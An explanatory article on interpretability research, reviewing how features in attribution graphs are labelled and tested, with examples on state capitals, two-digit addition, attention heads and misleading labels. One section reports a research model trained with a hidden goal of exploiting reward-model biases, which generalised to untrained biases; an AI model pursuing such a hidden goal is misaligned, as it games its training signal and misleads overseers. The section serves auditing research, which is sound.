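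In two of the five inhibition tests on this prompt, the most likely answer became "Texas", at 76% and 66%. This fits the idea that recognizing Texas leads to "Austin" only if the capital path is working. Some of the features labeled "Texas" may also promote the word itself, or activate features that do. A group of features can mainly detect Texas and still have this side effect, which becomes visible only after an intervention removes the stronger push toward "Austin".

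The most convincing tests replaced the state. Lindsey and colleagues ran a matching prompt about Oakland, found its "California" features, and added them to the Dallas prompt while inhibiting "Texas" at −2×. They repeated this with other places:

| Features added in place of "Texas" | Strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | +2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | +2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | +8× | Victoria, 92% |
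| China | +8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | +8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The label "Texas" predicts these results. If the group represents the place whose capital the model has to find, substituting another place should produce that place's capital. The label "say Austin" would give no reason to expect "Constantinople" after adding features about the Byzantine Empire. Features for places that aren't US states had to be added much more strongly, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places fit less naturally into a circuit already set up for a state.

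This test works only because the annotators grouped the "Texas" and "say Austin" features separately. If they had merged these kinds of features, the researchers would have added the "say Sacramento" features along with the "California" ones. The answer "Sacramento" would then be unsurprising, because the "say Sacramento" features directly promote that word.

Similar interventions supported the labels in the antonym circuit. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features, taken from an English prompt, made the model answer "little" in English, "minuscule" in French and a word for "tiny" in Chinese. The "say large" features became weaker, while features earlier in the circuit stayed the same. These results support labeling the antonym features as an operation that applies across languages, although the synonym features needed about four times their usual activation before the answer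 changed. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced "cold" in all three languages. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

In the acronym circuit, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "Group" at −1×. The probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, and the top answer became "ADA" (85%), followed by "DAM" and "DAN", all of which contain "DA" but no G. Inhibiting "say _A" or "say DA" at −1× had only a minor effect on the answer. The researchers point out that "say _A" contains a single feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and that "say _A" acts through "say DA". Inhibiting "say _A" at −5× did have an effect, but they report no corresponding result for "say DA".

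A weak result at −1× doesn't prove a label wrong, since other features may have the same effect. But if researchers can keep raising the intervention strength until something happens, a label will rarely clearly fail the test. The direction of the change is then better evidence than the strength needed to produce it.

### What a successful test confirms

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and supernodes before they measured any effects, so they could not rename a group to match the result. But they picked the intervention strengths by trial and error, and Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several patching ranges and reported the one with the largest effect.

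A more basic limitation comes from how the graphs work. Each arrow is a linear effect with attention held fixed, and the tests in *Circuit Tracing* hold attention fixed as well. If a researcher multiplies the activation of source $s$ by $M$, the direct change in the input to target $t$ is, leaving normalization aside,

$$\Delta h_t = (M - 1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the target's input before its threshold. Take an invented arrow of weight 2 from "Dallas" to "Texas". Inhibiting "Dallas" at −2× changes the input to "Texas" by (−2 − 1) × 2 = −6, which could easily switch "Texas" off. But the researcher could have worked that out from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct effects are nearly forced to appear, and that they are guaranteed if the patch ends at the target's own layer.

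So in a chain where A activates B, B activates C and C promotes a token, we learn little about the first arrow by inhibiting A. It is more informative to check whether C and the token's probability change as predicted. In the Dallas test, the drop in "Texas" is therefore weak evidence. The drop in "say Austin" is better evidence, at least if the effect passes through layers where the model is free to respond. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the model's answer as the most important evidence.

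None of these measurements depends on the wording of the labels. The activity of the "Texas" features would have fallen to zero whatever they were called. An experiment tests a label only if the label's meaning leads to a prediction, as it did when the researchers replaced Texas with California. The inhibition tests mostly check how certain groups of features are connected, while the replacement tests also check whether the researchers understood what those groups represent.

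### Similar labels, different effects

Some features look the same to an annotator but can have different effects when inhibited. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two middle-layer features that were active on a prompt asking for the color of grass. Both fired on similar text about green, mostly in code, and both promoted tokens related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other left it unchanged.

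The two features differ in which later features they connect to. The one that mattered connects to features for naming colors, including a "say green" feature. The other connects to features for hexadecimal color codes, the strings of digits and letters that represent colors on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A "green" label is accurate for both features, but on either prompt it would lead to a wrong prediction about the effect of inhibiting one of them.

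To find typical connections, the researchers used a measure that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced, called target-weighted expected residual attribution:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

$V_{ij}$ is the fixed weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ along the residual stream, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts. The fraction is large if $i$ tends to be strongly active when $j$ is. This filters out pairs that have a large weight but are never active together. The measure misses connections that run through attention, and it handles inhibition poorly because a feature that suppresses another is seldom active at the same time.

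The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, only one of which changed the answer on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On their scale, 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Evidence given to the model | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Activating contexts | 0.457 |
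| Contexts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Contexts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With contexts alone, the model did barely better than chance, and the token list hardly helped. Connections to later features helped more, but even the best score was far from 0. These are preliminary results on a small set of deliberately difficult cases, so they don't measure how often ordinary labels fail. They suggest that an annotator who has checked both contexts and promoted tokens may still not know whether a feature matters for the answer.

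### How closely the graphs match the model

Case studies can't establish how often a graph's predictions hold, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on their 18-layer model. In one, again on 20 prompts, they switched off each feature and compared the change in later features' activations with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two measures ranked the pairs in the same order.

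That is fairly strong agreement, but it concerns the effects of features on each other rather than on the output. It also doesn't account for the sign of the effect, which matters a great deal for a label. A graph could score well even if it was sometimes wrong about whether one feature activates or suppresses another.

In another test, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model that the graph describes. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). But the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. The two models diverged much faster in the size of the changes than in their direction.

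A label is therefore more reliable when it describes an effect a few layers away than when it describes one at the far end of the model. "Say Austin" acts on the output over a short distance, but "Dallas" acts through several groups of features, so a graph may get each step roughly right and still be wrong about their combined effect. The successful interventions don't contradict this, because they mostly changed whole supernodes and checked whether the result went up or down. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse and note that their graphs make far more detailed predictions than these tests can check.

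The published circuits are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues chose theirs from the roughly one quarter of prompts where the graphs gave them satisfying insight. They present the case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and say that the selection is undoubtedly biased by what their tools can detect. Success on these prompts therefore can't be used to estimate how reliable labels are on other prompts.

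### When attention makes the choice

A graph can also have accurate labels and still not explain why the model chose its answer. One example is the graph for the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, with options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It contains a "say B" feature, and there is no reason to doubt that label, but a model that picked B at random would need such a feature too.

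The model's choice of answer depends on attention. When the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, the answer stayed the same whatever else they changed. When they let the patterns change, activating "correct answer" features on option C made the model answer "C". They suspected that these features attract attention from the end of the prompt, where the model then copies the letter of the correct option. But they didn't know whether the features affected the attention heads directly.

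Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to find out. An attention head gives a score to each pair of positions: the query, which receives information, and the key, which may supply it. A higher score means that the query takes more from that key. The score depends on the residual streams at both positions, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders to split each stream into features. Apart from bias and error terms, the score is then

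$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \,(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j)$$

Here $i$ runs over the features at the query and $j$ over those at the key, $a$ is a feature's activation, $v$ is its vector, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers attention. A second calculation gives each head's contribution to each arrow in the graph, so an annotator can look up which heads matter and then why they attended where they did.

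For the World War II question, a fairly small set of heads carried the information about B. These heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, but more strongly when it calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by weakening the features on option B and adding them to A or C. The label "correct answer" describes only what triggers these features. They also draw attention to an option, whichever letter it has.

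The method also filled a gap in the antonym circuit. In the original French graph, the step from "small" to "large" ran through attention, and Lindsey and colleagues could only draw it as a dotted line. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries this step, and that "opposite" features at the query help direct those heads. Inhibiting those features made the model much less likely to say "grand" and more likely to give French synonyms of "small", such as "faible". This result more directly supports the idea that the features represent an operation.

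The researchers couldn't fully trace how the model recognizes 1945 as the correct answer, because error nodes hide the inputs from other positions. Their method explains the attention score for one pair of positions, but positions compete for attention, and the method doesn't automatically identify what made a head ignore the alternatives. Using autoencoders instead of transcoders also makes effects through MLP layers nonlinear, so arrows through those layers may hold only for the prompt studied.

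Labels explain less in another of their examples. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it answers "No". A "plausible properties" feature is active in the first case and a "discordant statements" feature in the second. Both receive strong input from features on the word "banana", many of them general features for nouns, and the differences between the two sets of inputs don't explain the different results. The two cases differ in which attention heads carry the information. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another does when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". An annotator could correctly label the features at both ends of these connections and still be unable to explain the answer without knowing which heads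 connect them.

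## Addition, where a feature's activity can be mapped completely

Researchers who label a feature from example text see only a sample of the places where it fires. Two-digit addition is an exception because there are only 10,000 problems of the form a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all of them and recorded when each feature was active. Researchers can use that record to check how good the labels based on example text are.

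### Operand plots

Each prompt had the form "calc: a+b=", and the researchers measured activations on the equals sign. Haiku's top answer was right every time. The results for one feature fill a grid of 100 by 100 cells, called an operand plot, with one number on each axis. Lindsey and colleagues explain how to read the shapes:

| Pattern in the plot | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical lines | One of the two numbers |
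| Diagonal lines | The sum |
| Isolated points | A particular combination of the two numbers |
| Regular repetition | A remainder, such as the last digit |
| Smeared shapes | An approximate value |

The plot shows completely what triggers the feature within these 10,000 prompts. It doesn't cover other kinds of text or show the feature's effects. To find those effects, the researchers looked at which numbers each feature promotes and how it connects to other features.

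### From 36 + 59 to 95

In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", an underscore stands for any digits and a tilde means "approximately". So "_6" is a number ending in 6, and "~92" is a number near 92. Features on the two numbers pick out their last digits and rough sizes. Attention carries this information to the equals sign, where most of the computation happens along separate routes:

- **Last digit:** "add _9" activates the lookup feature "_6 + _9", which activates "sum = _5".
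- **Rough size:** "add ~57" activates the lookup feature "~36 + ~60", which activates "sum ~92".

Both routes feed into "sum = _95" and the output "95". Neither gives the full answer alone, but 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had solved the problem, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That description doesn't match the two routes, so it would be a poor guide to labeling these nodes.

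### A lookup feature mistaken for a sum feature

Ameisen and colleagues write that they made numerous mistakes when labeling the addition features from example text alone. In one case, they mislabeled a "_6 + _9" feature as "sum = _5" because of what followed it in the examples.

An annotator could easily mislabel the lookup feature for 6 + 9 as "sum = _5", because adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 always gives a number ending in 5. But other pairs of digits, such as 2 + 3 and 7 + 8, also give sums ending in 5. Of the 10,000 problems, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, and at most 200 of those combine a 6 with a 9. A true "sum = _5" feature would fire on all 1,000, whereas the lookup feature stays inactive on at least 800. Example text doesn't reveal this difference to the annotator because it only shows where a feature fires.

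The addition can also be hard to see in the examples. Lindsey and colleagues found the "_6 + _9" feature active in price tables, academic citations and a list of astronomical observations. Each observation in that list lasts 38 or 39 minutes. The latest one starts at minute 6, and the feature fires just before its end time, minute 45. A reader sees a highlight followed by "45" and has to work out that the model is adding.

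The "_6 + _9" feature directly promotes numbers ending in 5, so the token list wouldn't have exposed the mistake. The promoted tokens and the following token both fit the label "sum = _5", but that label misdescribes what triggers the feature.

In the graph, this error removes the step that computes the digit:

| Labels | Path to the last digit |
|---|---|
| Correct | "_6" and "_9" → "_6 + _9" → "sum = _5" |
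| With the mistake | "_6" and "_9" → "sum = _5" → "sum = _5" |

If the node is mislabeled, the graph shows the 5 as soon as the two numbers are combined, but not how it was computed. The next node then looks like a duplicate, and an annotator would probably merge the two.

Poor labels also cause problems beyond a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues examined the fixed weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the connections made sense once they knew each feature's operand plot. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" features, "7 + 8" features and so on. These connections are part of an addition table that the model has memorized. If an annotator labeled all those lookup features "sum = _5", this part of the table would appear as a set of identical nodes.

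### Why one step is not enough

The lookup step is also mathematically necessary. Ameisen and colleagues show that a CLT feature can't detect an exact sum if it receives information about the two numbers separately. Before its threshold, such a feature's input has the form

$$h(a,b) = g(a) + k(b) + c$$

where $g$ depends only on the first number, $k$ only on the second, and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

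$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides equal $g(1) + g(2) + k(3) + k(4) + 2c$. Suppose the feature is meant to detect sums of 5, so it fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold $\theta$, and their total is above $2\theta$. The terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must also be above $\theta$. The feature therefore also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although those sums are 4 and 6. The researchers call this the parallelogram constraint.

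A lookup feature for 1 + 4 avoids this problem. If the 1 and the 4 each contribute 1 unit of input and the threshold is 1.5, the feature fires only when both are present. A later feature can then fire when any of the lookup features for 1 + 4, 2 + 3 and the other pairs is active.

Annotators can use this to check their labels. If a node labeled "sum = _5" gets all its input from features that each describe just one of the numbers, the label must be wrong. In the 36 + 59 graph, this check would have given annotators a reason to doubt the mistaken label even without an operand plot.

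### Suppressing parts of the circuit

Ameisen and colleagues tested the circuit by suppressing groups of features at −1×:

| Suppressed group | Result |
|---|---|
| "_6" | The last-digit route shuts down, and the answer becomes 98 |
| "_9" | The last-digit route shuts down, and the answer becomes 91 |
| "~30" or "~59" | The low-precision route weakens, and the last-digit route is unaffected |
| "_6 + _9" | The answers spread over a range of 5 |
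| "sum = _95" | The answers spread over a wider range |

The tests are good evidence that the model handles last digits and rough size separately, but Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular digits. The idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself fits only one of the two results. Without the 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the right tens digit and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

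These tests wouldn't have caught the labeling mistake either. On 36 + 59, an annotator would expect the last digit to become uncertain after suppressing either a "_6 + _9" feature or a "sum = _5" feature. A different problem with the same answer, such as 37 + 58, would distinguish the two labels, because only a "sum = _5" feature should fire on it.

### The same feature in a journal citation

Given the citation "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", Haiku predicts "995" with 98.6% probability, which completes the year 1995. The journal's volume number is 36. Lindsey and colleagues found features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. The "_6 + _9" feature from the addition problems is also active here.

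Suppressing this feature at −2× had only a weak direct effect on the output. But activity in the "sum = _95" and "say 995" features that depend on it fell to zero, and the most likely answers became "997" (55%) and "993" (22%).

The researchers then suppressed "_6 + _9" at −1× and added a "_9 + _9" feature in its place. The top answer became "998" at 67%, changing the year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was now using the last digit of 9 + 9. This confirms that the feature supplies a last digit to later steps, even outside ordinary arithmetic. Replacing a "sum = _5" feature with a "sum = _8" feature should have the same effect, so the evidence for what triggers the feature comes from the operand plot rather than this experiment.

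### When 9 is not the final answer

A lookup feature's result can also be an intermediate value. Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". In the graph by Lindsey and colleagues, the "4 + 5" features have two effects:

- They directly promote the output "9", which would be wrong here.
- They activate features that use 9 as an input, including a multiplication feature, "3 × 9 → 27", that leads to the right answer.

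The label "say 9" describes only the first effect, so it would make the features look like a source of error on this prompt. The label "4 + 5" describes the trigger but doesn't show that the features push toward a wrong answer. The researchers' label, "4 + 5 → 9", is better because it gives both the inputs and the result without implying that the model will say 9.

Other features detect that the code will multiply a sum by something. They strengthen both lookup steps and activate a feature that seems to mark 9 as an intermediate result. This last feature suppresses "9" more than any other output, so it might stop the model from answering too early. But this effect is weak in the graph, and the strongest inputs against "9" come from error nodes, so Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the suppression matters in the real model. "Suppress 9" would therefore be a risky label for the feature,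 even though it accurately describes the token list.

### Sums that become months

Intermediate sums also occur when the final answer isn't a number. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

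The researchers tested this by copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from questions about months into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the copying never made the model more likely to name a month.

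Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Feucht and colleagues plotted the neurons' activity on grids and found similar patterns for months, weekdays and hours. The same neurons can help produce "14" on one prompt and "February" on another, so a label based on either output would be too narrow.

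Two of these neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction, but one neuron's activation is always negative, so they have opposite effects. Anyone who compared only the output vectors might mistake them for duplicates. CLT features can't cause this confusion because their activations are never negative.

Llama's neurons also differ from CLT features in a way that affects the parallelogram constraint. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smooth threshold function and multiplies the result by the other. A hypothetical neuron whose two sums are $a + b - 4$ and $6 - a - b$ would have a positive output for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but zero output for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which is impossible for a CLT feature. The graphs from a transcoder trained on such a model could therefore include lookup steps that are necessary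 for the transcoder but not for the model.

Some evidence suggests that transcoders find the right parts of Llama's addition mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that, in three open transcoders, most of the features writing to the relevant part of the residual stream correspond to neurons from the group of 28 and have similar activity grids. Removing these features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The transcoders also contained weaker features that match the neurons less well, which the paper treats as artifacts of training. An annotator could map an artifact's activity on all 10,000 problems and describe its trigger perfectly without learning anything about how the model adds.

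*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) explains addition through periodic patterns in how models represent numbers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that some of the less important features in Haiku that are roughly periodic and hard to interpret might be side effects of those patterns. But some important features, such as one for sums that start with 95, don't fit a periodic description.

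### From numbers to vaguer concepts

Complete plots have also shown that example text was misleading in another numerical task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. The researchers chose features from this prompt, then plotted how strongly each promotes every two-digit ending for about 100 starting years.

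The plot for one of the most influential features shows that it mainly promotes endings above 60, whatever the starting year. It would support "62" even if the war began in 1790. In its examples, though, the feature fires on later years in lists of dates, which suggests the label "greater than". Goodfire isn't sure why the examples and the plot don't match. One explanation is that a feature's list of promoted tokens is fixed, so no single feature can directly promote "any year after this one" for every starting year. That takes several features that respond to different starting years. One such feature in the study responds only to starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes endings from just above 10 to about 30. "Greater than" may be a good label for the whole group, but each feature needs a narrower one.

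Ameisen and colleagues expect labeling to be much harder for something like refusals, where dozens of features may differ only slightly. They suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity" combine features that do different jobs at different depths. This is plausible, but the addition work can't show how often it happens. They don't report how many labeling mistakes they made, and addition may be unusual because the 6 and the 9 are often not visible in the example text, whereas a feature for Texas usually fires near words obviously connected to the state.

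For factual questions, a researcher could build something like an operand plot. One axis would list the 50 US states, and the other would list questions about each state's capital, largest city, governor and nickname. A "Texas" feature should be active along the whole Texas row, and a "say a capital" feature along the whole capital column. A "say Austin" feature should be active only where they cross. The plot would be complete for those 200 prompts, and it would distinguish features that look alike in example text. Choosing axes for "harmful request" would be harder, because nobody can list every kind of harm or every way of asking for it.

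## Features whose labels mislead

For two-digit addition, researchers could check a feature's label against every problem that activates the feature. They can't do this for most features, so they discover a wrong label only when they compare the feature's contexts with its output weights or test it on new prompts. Lindsey et al. and Ameisen et al. found several features whose most obvious labels would mislead a reader of the graph.

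### Firing before "Austin" but suppressing it

In Haiku's late layers, Lindsey and colleagues often saw features that typically fire right before a certain token but have a strong negative weight to it. In the Dallas example, they noticed one alongside the "say Austin" features that fires where "Austin" is the likely next word and lowers that word's logit.

An annotator who went by the activating contexts could easily label this feature "say Austin", which would reverse the last link of a chain. Take the invented "Texas" node from earlier, with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 into a "say Austin" feature. Suppose it has the same weight into a suppressing feature, whose weight to the "Austin" logit is −0.4. The two routes then contribute

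$$\text{through "say Austin": } 2 \times 1.5 \times 0.8 = +2.4$$

$$\text{through the suppressing feature: } 2 \times 1.5 \times (-0.4) = -1.2$$

The suppressing feature cancels half the effect of the other one, but if both are labeled "say Austin", the graph seems to contain two routes from Texas to the answer that reinforce each other. Merging the two features into a supernode would also make intervention results confusing. Ignoring thresholds, removing the "Texas" input to the whole group would lower the logit by only 1.2, so the genuine "say Austin" feature would look half as important as it is.

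Pruning keeps these features because it counts a strong negative arrow as much as a positive one. But the mistake is easy to avoid, because the arrow from the feature to the "Austin" logit is negative and "Austin" should be near the top of the feature's list of suppressed tokens. These features are also in late layers, where token lists are most informative. The people or programs likely to make the mistake are mainly those that label features from text alone.

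### Why a model might suppress its own answer

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence. The idea makes sense because training rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct top answers. Suppose only two words could come next, and one of them is right 90% of the time. If the model gives that word a probability of $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.9 \ln p - 0.1 \ln (1-p)$$

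The loss is about 0.41 at $p = 0.98$ and about 0.33 at $p = 0.90$. A feature that reduces an overconfident prediction from 98% to 90% would therefore lower the loss without changing the model's top answer.

A suppressing feature can have very little effect on the output probability. If one had lowered the "Austin" logit by 1 on the Dallas prompt, removing its effect would raise the probability of "Austin" only from 98% to about 99.3%. An annotator who expected a "say Austin" feature might dismiss this small increase as noise, although removing a "say Austin" feature should lower the probability.

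The hypothesis is uncertain, and Lindsey and colleagues don't know exactly what the features do, why they are so common, or why they are prominent only in late layers. A similar feature from their work on rhyming poems lowers "rabbit" but raises "ra" and "bit". The model could still write "rabbit" by producing "ra" and then "bit", so this feature might partly affect how the model splits the word into tokens, rather than how confident it is in the word.

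Earlier research had found individual neurons that affect confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes two groups of them, with examples from GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M:

- **Entropy neurons** act largely through the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size. A neuron that makes the stream larger can shrink the differences between logits and so make the prediction less certain.
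- **Token frequency neurons** move the model's prediction toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. When the models were less confident, their predictions tended to be closer to those frequencies.

Neither group is defined by its effect on one word. The neurons make it more plausible that models have parts dedicated to regulating confidence, but they don't show that the "Austin" feature is one of them. Attribution graphs hold the normalization denominators fixed, so a feature that worked like an entropy neuron would have no arrow for its main effect.

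### Twelve prompts and no "say during" feature

A label can also have the right sign but be too broad. "Say during" is an example, because Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that fired on all twelve of their "during" prompts, and features in larger CLTs seemed even narrower.

This is an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a person would expect one broad one. To take an invented case, one feature might promote "during" after a historical event, as in "The castle burned down", and another might promote it in medical reports, as in "Bleeding occurred". Their token lists could look the same, so an annotator who relied on those lists would label both features "say during". That label would leave out the historical or medical context each feature needs to fire.

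Suppressing the "historical" feature may make "during" less likely in the sentence about the castle but not in the medical report. A researcher who knows the feature only by the label "say during" might conclude that it is unreliable or that the model completes the medical sentence in an entirely different way. But the model may be using the same general mechanism with a different feature. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues note that, because of feature splitting, the overlap they find between prompts is only a lower bound on how much the mechanisms have in common.

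Some narrow features also have gaps that a label is unlikely to mention. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some examples of its concept because a more specific feature covers them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The natural label, "US cities", would wrongly predict that the feature activates on those two.

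A smaller CLT might have more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation. Grouping narrow features into supernodes works for a single graph, but it takes a lot of manual work and probably loses information. Ameisen and colleagues expect that a real solution will need features at several levels of generality, and they point to the "Matryoshka" autoencoders that others have proposed for this. Their test covers one word and twelve prompts, which is too small to establish how narrow a typical "say X" feature is. It does show that an annotator shouldn't assume a feature is general just because the tokens it promotes are simple.

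### A concept that was active in every dialog

In one case, the text that researchers searched for activating contexts gave a very incomplete picture of when a feature fires.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein had developed with a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Its training included fictional documents about an Oxford study that listed such biases. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training then reinforced the model's exploitation of some of the listed biases. The model also began to exploit others it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general strategy.

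Anthropic later observed the same pattern in a replication that used 100 test prompts for each bias. Training on pairs of better and worse responses made the model exploit both trained and untrained biases more.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features to examine the original model's internals. The CLT's training text included the fictional documents but no dialogs between a human and an assistant. In this kind of text, one feature fired almost exclusively on passages about the study or the biases, so "Fictional study of reward-model biases" would have been a sensible label.

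They then formatted 100 short questions and statements as dialogs in which the assistant is about to reply, and the feature was active in all of them. Without the dialog format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases. They concluded that training had tied the concept of these biases to the assistant character, whatever the conversation was about.

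They also found five related features whose top contexts were harder to interpret, so they had to identify them on other grounds. The five features showed a similar preference for dialogs, although one was active in only about a fifth of them:

| Feature | Active in dialogs | Active without dialog format |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model biases (main feature) | 100% | 1% |
| Related feature 1 | 100% | 0% |
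| Related feature 2 | 19% | 1% |
| Related feature 3 | 68% | 0% |
| Related feature 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Related feature 5 | 100% | 3% |

These rates alone would fit the label "assistant dialog" just as well. The graphs and interventions are better evidence of a connection to the biases. In a graph for a self-referential verse after a poem, the bias features get most of their input from features for dialogs and AI. The bias features and features for poetry together activate features for adding something to a text that seems finished. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

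Another test used a question about law schools. In 50 sampled continuations, 42% told the user to call 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged the user to vote, both behaviors that the biases favor. Suppressing the features lowered these shares to 6% and 0%. A reader would not have predicted such specific changes from an "assistant dialog" label.

However, the bias features don't explain all of the biased behavior. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph shows stronger paths to "chocolate" that don't depend on those features. Some of these paths start from features for herbs and other ordinary recipe topics, so an annotator who searched only for features about reward models would have missed them.

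Even within a well-sampled kind of text, common examples can make a feature look more specific than it is. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they struggled to tell from example text whether a feature responded only to a limited set of inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were so common in the dataset.

### When only the graph gives the label

Some labels depend on the graph even though the activating contexts are easy to describe. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, and Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. In the graph for this reply, they labeled one group of features "unknown name". The contexts alone would suggest "last name", because the features consistently fire on last names.

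The researchers chose the label based on the group's connections. The features get input from the name's tokens and from a general feature for first names, and they activate "can't answer" features. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan and for known answers suppress them. The pattern suggests that the model treats a name as unknown unless it recognizes the person. With the label "last name", a reader wouldn't see why a surname should lead the model to decline a question.

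This label has weaker support than the graph suggests, though. Lindsey and colleagues expected that activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question would make Haiku decline to answer. But with the features at 20 times their normal activation, Haiku still answered "Basketball" with 99% probability. The features may capture only part of how the model handles unfamiliar names. A label inferred from connections can therefore fit the graph well and still lead to a wrong prediction.

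### A law feature that just means "Texas"

In the Dallas graph, one feature in the "Texas" supernode fires on text about law and government in Texas, although the prompt has nothing to do with law. Lindsey and colleagues describe such features as having several facets, and here only the Texas facet matters. Through later features, it helps determine which state's capital the model names.

"Texas law" accurately describes what activates this feature across many texts, but in the Dallas graph it would suggest that the model used information about legislation to produce "Austin". "Texas" describes the feature's role on this prompt, but it would be too vague for a prompt such as "The highest criminal court in the state containing Dallas is the", where the feature's connection to law might help the model produce "Texas Court of Criminal Appeals".

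Annotators can keep the narrow label for the feature and name the supernode after the facet its members share, as with the "Digital" supernode in the acronym graph. The supernode's name misleads only if someone takes it as a description of each feature and applies it to another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues consider a feature interpretable as long as its overall meaning stays the same, even if different facets matter on different prompts.

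### How far imperfect labels can take a researcher

Experiments from before attribution graphs took their current form suggest that a feature's connections can make up for missing text examples. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues ran eight or nine blind case studies (the paper gives both numbers) on randomly chosen transcoder features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. The researchers had to work out what each feature detects without seeing the text that activates it, though they could use activations and circuits from actual prompts.

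The researchers traced the inputs of feature 355 back to earlier features and used the weights to find which tokens trigger those. The inputs at the feature's own position pointed to a semicolon. Inputs from earlier positions pointed to a year, an opening parenthesis and, through a feature in layer 6, a surname. The researchers guessed from this that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations, and confirmed it when they finally looked at the text.

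The rules allowed prompt-specific information about features in the first MLP layer. These features often respond to a single token, so knowing which of them are active can reveal much of the hidden prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran six of the studies under stricter rules that banned this information.

Random selection makes these studies more convincing than a few handpicked successes, but there were fewer than ten, all on a small model that was already old at the time. They also tested only whether researchers could work out what triggers a feature, whereas the labels of features like the one that suppresses "Austin" misdescribe their effect on the output.

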